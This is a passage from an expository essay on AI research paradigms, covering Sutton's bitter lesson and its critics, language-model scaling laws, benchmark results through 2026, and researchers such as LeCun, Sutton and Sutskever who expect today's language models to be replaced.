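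*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) provides a better test. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for words connected with five approaches. Their results and interviews suggest that machine learning did have fashions. Bayesian networks and decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines followed in the mid-1990s, and a newer family of Bayesian models caught up with them in the 2000s. But all these methods were reasonably competitive on accuracy, and none replaced the rest.

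After 2013, papers about deep learning multiplied while the number about other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson attribute part of this to career incentives, since the safest way to publish a record score was to make a small change to the system that held the record. By 2019 a challenger, whatever its merits, therefore faced a much larger obstacle than support vector machines had ever faced.

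### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that during a research project of two or three years, researchers have roughly the same computers, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its cost halves every two years, it falls to a tenth in about seven years and to a thousandth in twenty.

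Sutton grants that a program could in principle combine expert knowledge with faster computers, but he thinks the two conflict in practice because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. The knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and eventually someone succeeds with the opposite approach. The lesson is bitter because the winning program uses so little of what researchers had worked out about the subject.

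Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem able to use unlimited computation. He also argues against writing knowledge down at all, because the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, are endlessly complex. He thinks people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding, and he recalls that they "were not good losers". The match is good evidence for deep search but weaker evidence for general methods, since Deep Blue also relied on chess-specific chips and hand-written rules. Learning played little part in the victory, as Sutton says.

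Go fits Sutton's argument better. Programmers had long tried to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and he considers that work irrelevant, or worse, once search ran on a large scale. AlphaGo still began by imitating people. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Part of that margin came from a better network design, but AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need human games.

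Sutton's dates for speech recognition are less secure. He writes that statistical methods beat knowledge-based ones in a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA first ran such a contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next. Sutton may have been thinking of Harpy, the most successful program from DARPA's 1970s project. It searched a large network of states but relied on a hand-written grammar. The later date does little to weaken his argument. Speech recognition went through the same change again when neural networks, with even less built-in knowledge, overtook hidden Markov models.

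In vision, researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which describe small patches of a picture in a way that changes little when the picture is resized or rotated. Sutton writes that researchers have now discarded all of this and build only convolution and a few similar assumptions into modern networks. That goes a little too far. Researchers had been right that edges matter, since AlexNet's first layer learned to detect them without hand-designed detectors.

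### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still needed just as much human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that also had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose a network's architecture, plan its training and label its examples.

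Brooks mentions a stop sign with tape on it, which one network classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they can recognise red in almost any light. Engineers could build that ability into the network or collect enough labelled pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks regards the labels as another way of putting human knowledge into the network.

Sutton's best defence is that some human input is far more general than other input. Researchers have used convolution for photographs, speech and Go boards, while a rule about bishops is useful only in chess. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones, and convolution comes close to that. The defence doesn't work for labels, since ImageNet's 1,000 categories are the kind of specific knowledge that Sutton wanted to leave out.

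Brooks's points about cost are a stronger objection to Sutton's argument, because Sutton derives his lesson from the falling price of computation. Brooks reported that some computer architects thought the time it took for a chip's computing power to double was stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 66 years. Many of the newest networks were already so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford them. Up to 2019, bigger budgets and specialised chips made up for the slowdown, but budgets and the gains from specialised chips can't grow forever.

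### Were the cases chosen after the fact?

Sutton wrote when all four contests were over, and he chose tasks with a clear score. Other episodes went the opposite way. The General Problem Solver was a general method based on search, and expert systems overtook it by adding knowledge. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers built parallel computers for general logical deduction, but the results were disappointing. Sutton can reply that knowledge always helps at first, but he doesn't say how long the long run is. Whenever methods built on human knowledge are ahead, a defender can answer that the long run hasn't arrived yet, much as Lenat could always say that Cyc was still too small.

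A later study examined computer vision, one of the four fields, more systematically. According to the encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson*, it covered twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. His vision example was evidently not unusual for that field, though other fields may have developed differently.

The idea is also much older than the essay, which weakens the charge of hindsight. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI progress was disappointing because computers had about a millionth of the processing power of an intelligent nervous system. He thought researchers were struggling to find solutions that needed little computing power, and that such solutions might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane without a strong enough engine, and wrote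 that "with enough power anything will fly."

John McCarthy disagreed within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in processing power.

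Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in a decade, which was far too optimistic. He repeated the general claim after Deep Blue's victory, writing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The decisive results in Go and vision came later, so they count as successful predictions for this view. McCarthy was also partly right, because those results depended on training methods as well, and hardly anyone in AI used those methods in 1976.

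### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats computation as a single resource that gets cheaper for everyone. Hooker (2020) disputes this in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example. Training them consists mostly of multiplications that could run at the same time, but ordinary processors ran instructions largely one after another and fetched every number from memory through a single channel. Several parallel computers of the 1980s were little help because they were designed for logic programs. Processors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, yet neural networks were out of favour for much of that time. Graphics chips then removed the bottleneck. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise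 cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

Her argument is also a reason to doubt that the decade list predicts what comes next. By 2019 companies were designing chips specifically for deep learning. Capsule networks were a new design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported that year that these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so few companies would make one for an unproven idea. Deep learning could therefore stay dominant even if a better method appeared.

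Hooker admits that it's hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on other hardware. Favourable hardware also doesn't guarantee that a method will stay dominant, since symbolic AI had its own languages and workstations in the 1980s and still lost its lead. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can help shape new hardware, and the dominant paradigm affects which tools people develop. Deep learning's chips are therefore partly a result of its success.

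### Which way the changes went

Sutton does not claim that deep learning will last. His examples are a series of replacements, and in speech recognition the hidden Markov model replaced earlier methods and was later replaced itself. He and Domingos disagree mainly about what comes next. On Domingos's view, the successor could be almost anything, including an old technique, while on Sutton's it should use more computation and depend less on what people already know.

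The record from the late 1980s to 2019 supports Sutton. Programs for language, vision and Go all came to depend less on existing human knowledge, and none of these fields went back to hand-written knowledge as its main method.

In the first thirty years, the shifts from learning machines to symbolic planning and from general search to expert systems both increased the role of human knowledge. The dominant methods therefore moved in the direction Sutton describes for only about thirty of his "70 years of AI research." Computation became rapidly cheaper throughout those later years, so they offer little guidance about what would happen if prices stopped falling.

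## Scaling as the dominant view, 2020 to 2026

Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that methods that use more computation tend to do best, but he didn't estimate how much a program would improve with ten times as much. A year later, researchers at OpenAI published formulas that predicted this improvement for language models. The formulas gave companies a reason to spend far more on training, and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, most of the industry's investment went into scaling too. Scaling language models this far would not have been practical without the transformer, a new type of neural network.

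### How the transformer sped up training

Google's 2016 translation system used a recurrent network, which read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. It needed the summary from word 499 to process word 500, so extra chips couldn't start on later words before the earlier ones were done. Information from early words also tended to fade as the summary changed.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which drops the running summary and compares words directly. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what to look for), a key (what the word offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). It multiplies the query of one word by the keys of the others to get match scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

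attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights.

After the words "the pears that he bought at the market", the next word should be "were". If only the two nouns matter, and "pears" gets a match score of 2 and "market" a score of 0, the weights are 88% and 12%, so the network mostly uses the information that "pears" is plural. The distance between the words does not affect this calculation, whereas programs that counted short word sequences failed when the words were too far apart.

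During training the whole text is available, so a transformer can make these comparisons for every word at the same time, which suits graphics chips well. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight such chips. It scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, and used about 30% of that system's computation. The drawback, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from a million for 1,000 words to 100 million for 10,000 words.

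### The scaling laws

To measure how well a language model predicts text, researchers look at the probability it gave to each token (a word or word fragment) that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They found that the error L followed simple formulas:

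L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, when only the number of parameters, N, limits the model

L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095, when only the number of training tokens, D, limits it

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters reduced the error by 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The error of a wide network with 6 layers was within 3% of that of one with 48. They saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must flatten eventually.

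"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same amount of text for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

The advice from Kaplan's group turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's group had judged short training runs by looking partway into long ones. Engineers normally make the updates to a model smaller towards the end of a run, and measuring before this happened made short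 training look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Their formula has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The other terms are the extra error from a limited model and from limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

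L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives the following errors when both size and data grow tenfold:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total error | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 14.2% |
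| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

The first tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens lowers the error by 0.40, and the next lowers it by 0.18. Each takes about a hundred times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If only the model or only the data grew tenfold from the first row, the error would fall only to 2.33. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the two exponents are almost equal, which is why the best ratio stays at around 20 tokens per parameter.

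The third row is less certain than the first two because Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in computation widens. These "laws" are fitted curves, and the first set misdirected some very expensive training runs within two years.

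### What average error leaves out

The formulas don't directly predict what a model can do. In a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen explains why a small drop in error can matter a lot. Early in training, a model improves quickly by learning which letters and words are common. Later gains come from rarer and harder cases. For example, a model that always picked the right pronoun for "Janelle" would have an average error less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guessed "he" or "she", but readers would notice a wrong pronoun at once. Gwern argues that to keep improving, a model must eventually learn the facts and reasoning behind the text. He concedes that this might have required more text than exists or an impossibly large model.

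*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that this might be because it read text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance while still reading in only one direction, so at least in this case, researchers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

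Some of the jumps depend on the scoring method. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this effect, but some of the jumps they reported occurred on multiple-choice questions, where it doesn't apply.

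Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that certain abilities appeared only once a model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four tasks from Wei's list and found smooth S-shaped curves. Its forecasts of when performance would rise sharply were often accurate, even though they were based only on models that did slightly better than chance. The two results are compatible, because forecasters can predict the rise from models that already score slightly above chance but have little evidence to use when every model is still at chance.

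Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as prediction error fell. On others it jumped, fluctuated or got worse. Some of this irregularity may come from testing too narrow a range of models. One reading test showed no trend in one set of models and a clearer trend in a set that covered a wider range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that prediction error and ability correspond closely as long as the training text stays the same, but companies change their training text frequently.

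### The weak view and the strong view

The weak scaling view is that current methods will keep improving with more computation, more data and larger models. The strong view adds that AGI needs no further basic idea. Someone can hold the weak view and still think that current methods will never reach AGI.

In a 2020 essay, Gwern stated the strong version of the scaling view, that once researchers have a design that scales, "we can simply train ever larger" networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The essay named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, as believers. It described DeepMind as convinced that it still had to "find the right algorithms" one by one.

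Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, still holds the strong view. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described a 2017 internal document in which he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can "scale to the moon", and two technical measures that keep large training runs stable. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a nearly as strong claim in January 2025, when he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI".

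Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has committed only to the weak view. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* quotes him saying that scaling will "at the minimum" be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety" of it. Elsewhere, he listed hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the abilities that models still lacked.

The disagreement depends on how far a transformer trained with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raised this question in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published in September. Nobody knows how to measure the gap. If it is small, scale may be enough, but if it is large, someone will probably find a better method before scale closes it.

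The strong view is also harder to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that the claim about falling error could be shown to be false, but the claim about new abilities can't, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Amodei's forecast does set a deadline of ten years.

### How the recipe changed

In 2020 scaling meant training a larger transformer on more text. Laboratories have changed this recipe several times since then and kept the name.

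The balance between model size and training data shifted more than once. After Chinchilla, developers trained on far more text per parameter, and many then went well beyond Hoffmann's ratio. In 2024 Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Training a small model for this long does not give the lowest error for a given training budget, but a small model costs less to run, so a company with many users can save money overall.

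Many developers also use a mixture of experts, an idea from the early 1990s, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so it can store as much as a very large model with a fraction of the computation. The simple link between size and computation in the early formulas doesn't hold for such models, because it depends on a model using all its parameters for every token.

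A bigger change was to use more computation on each answer. A transformer does roughly the same work for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each one as input for the next, and so do more work on a hard problem. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting models to do this helped only those with more than about 100 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1 learned to do it through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation used for training or answering. On the olympiad qualifying exam, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score from 74% to 83%.

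Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees "the same scaling" in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, across many kinds of tasks. Patel objected that reinforcement learning has no published scaling law comparable to those for pre-training. A steady rise on one company's chart is weaker evidence than a formula that outsiders can test on new models, as Besiroglu and colleagues tested Hoffmann's formula.

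Companies also connected models to other software. In a coding agent, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. The agent can read files, change them, run the tests and correct its mistakes. Much of the improvement comes from the model, but people also wrote the tools and the program that connects them to the model.

Whether all this is still one method depends on how broadly "method" is defined. The mixture of experts and the new balance of data are changes of technique. Reasoning at answer time is a bigger change, because models learn it largely from reward rather than from predicting text. But the research programme has kept its base, since every leading language model still starts with pre-training. A model that matched them without pre-training, or one that kept changing its own weights as people used it,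 would belong to a different programme.

These changes weaken the strong view as worded in 2020, because laboratories did not simply train ever larger networks. Amodei's version holds up better because, by his own account, his list already allowed for reinforcement learning. But the list covers so many possible changes that few successful systems could count against his version. To make the claim testable, its advocates have to say in advance which new ingredient would refute it.

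### Results to late 2026

Scores have risen quickly on nearly every measure, including some that researchers designed to be very hard.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Besiroglu and his colleagues worked, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player also has to discover the goal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time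 horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

| Measure | Earlier best result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
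| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

The two FrontierMath figures come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI (2026) replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections could account for part of the rise but not most of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch now considers the tier saturated, so it can't measure further progress.

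GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that feeds a test to a model and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. Only the lower score is comparable with other companies' models. The difference of 37 percentage points came from software around the same trained network, so the higher score is relevant to what a finished product can do but is poor evidence for the power of a larger network.

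In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR cautions that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the latest figure is only a lower limit. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and more than six months since 2019, but a correction in March reduced the estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. Most of the tasks also involve software and have a clear measure of success, so the results may not apply to messier work.

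None of these trends isolates the effect of scale. The faster growth on Epoch's index began the year OpenAI released o1, so it could reflect reinforcement learning as much as size. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, and the leading American laboratories have published few such figures since, so outsiders can't plot these scores against size and computation the way Kaplan and Hoffmann plotted error.

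### Data, cost and reliability

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (Transformer magazine, 2026) finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon. Scaling may still become too expensive or run short of material.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would probably start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but further repeats soon add little. Laboratories also train on model-generated text and on problems with checkable answers, neither of which the early formulas covered.

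Ben Cottier and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, or tenfold about every two years and eight months, and would pass $1 billion for a single model by 2027. So far, revenue has kept up at some companies. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but added that this can't continue forever.

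Reliability improves more slowly than headline scores suggest. METR's usual horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. In METR's first study, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that models still slow research down because they have poor judgment and can't check their own work well enough. He said a model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive.

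### How much comes from better algorithms?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given prediction error about every eight months since 2012. They still attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in recent years to larger amounts of computation, and the rest to algorithms. The history since 2020 would support scaling less if algorithms accounted for most of the progress.

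Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT questioned this division in 2025. The earlier work implied that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's group removed known improvements one at a time from small models, and added published estimates for others, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage was modest in small models but grew with the amount of computation.

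This counts against Gwern's suggestion in 2020 that large recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at least at an affordable price. Credit is also hard to split between scale and algorithms, because the best algorithm depends on the scale. The advantage of a future rival to the transformer could also depend on scale, so it might look like a minor improvement or none at all in the small experiments that most researchers can afford.

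## Researchers who expect language models to be replaced

Since 2024, investors have funded several well-known researchers to look for a successor to today's language models. Most of these researchers helped build the methods they now want to replace, but they disagree about what these models lack.

### LeCun and prediction without words

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. In one argument against language models, which he made in talks in 2023, LeCun assumed that each token a model writes has a small chance, e, of introducing an error the answer can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)^n.

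| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. Current models often recheck their reasoning, and coding agents run tests and repair what fails. If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens but corrects 99% of them, it leaves one uncorrected error per 100,000 tokens. Its chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected error then rises from almost zero to about 90%.

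A weaker version of the argument fits the evidence better. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task. On that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR measured about 15 minutes for such a model. Longer tasks are therefore harder in much the way LeCun described, but the growth in METR's horizons since GPT-4 means that the chance of failing in any given minute has fallen by more than 99%.

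LeCun's other argument is about what text leaves out. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had read. Critics reply that most visual data is repetitive, and that people born blind grow up no less intelligent. LeCun answers that the repetition is useful, because a learner can find regularities only in data that contains them.

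His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a hidden part, and a third tries to predict the second list from the first. In a video of a car driving past a tree, a system that predicts pixels has to guess where each leaf will be, while JEPA can omit the leaves from its description and keep the car. The networks may learn to describe every scene with the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so the designers need extra measures to prevent this.

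Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on only 62 hours of recordings from robots. The system chooses a movement by predicting the results of many possible ones and picking the one that should bring it closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using it could move objects it had never seen before. Meta put the success rate at 65% to 80% for picking things up and placing them elsewhere. These results are good evidence that the approach works for short physical tasks, but AMI Labs eventually hopes for much more, such as planning a company's entry into a new market.

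LeCun also says that a teenager learns to drive in tens of hours. The Transformer article, whose author logged 50 hours of driving in Florida, compares this with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 100,000 times as much practice. But Waymo's system isn't a language model, and the criticism that it needs far more practice applies to neural networks in general, including LeCun's.

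The term "world model" can make LeCun's side look larger than it is. He said on a podcast that he means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). Fei-Fei Li, who runs World Labs, distinguishes between renderers, which produce convincing images, simulators, which get the physics right, and planners, which work out what a robot should do. Many companies build renderers by predicting pixels, the method LeCun rejects.

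If he is right, the field would stop building AI around predicting text but would keep using deep learning. V-JEPA 2 is itself a neural network made of transformers and trained by backpropagation.

### Sutton and learning that never stops

Richard Sutton announced in July 2026 that he was leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the goal as an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, which is roughly what a human brain uses, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700 watts.

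Sutton's case rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation. The agent has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Dwarkesh Patel described the implication for language models in the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025). Language models can't learn on the job, he wrote, so they will need a new architecture however large they get, and an agent with that architecture won't need a separate training phase.

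One obstacle to leaving training switched on is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it knew before. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. The network kept learning when they used continual backpropagation, their method of resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units at every step.

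This is the strongest evidence for Sutton's view, because it shows that standard training fails at something animals do all the time. But the networks were small, and the fix, a modest addition to backpropagation, might also work for a language model.

Language models also adapt during use in a limited way, by using whatever is in their input, including notes from earlier conversations. Sutton doesn't count this as learning. The disagreement is about whether reading notes is a good enough substitute for learning. It probably is for remembering a client's preferences, but much less so for acquiring a skill that takes months of practice.

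Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson. They could absorb the whole internet and get better with more computation, but the internet is finite and made by people. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed objects that a person must decide which synthetic data is good. To generate data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, he says engineers would first have to understand the problem. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that teams of engineers keep correcting the simulator, and he wants the agent to do that itself.

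IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) offers some support. A model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it discovered for itself, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal tasks. This is a single test, and having a model choose its own training data is only part of what Sutton wants.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton calling deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and needing "a thorough reworking". Oak Lab could therefore end pre-training and change backpropagation. But the agent he describes would have a trillion parameters learned from data, so it would still belong to the broad tradition of neural networks.

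### Sutskever's two ages

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said scaling had been a low-risk investment because companies knew they would get something from more data and computation, but that it also led them all to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas".

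His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He has also seen a model fix one bug by introducing another, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

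A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Llama 3's training text was about 100,000 times as long. One reply is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Another reply, which he addresses less fully, is that a company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, so it can afford very inefficient training.

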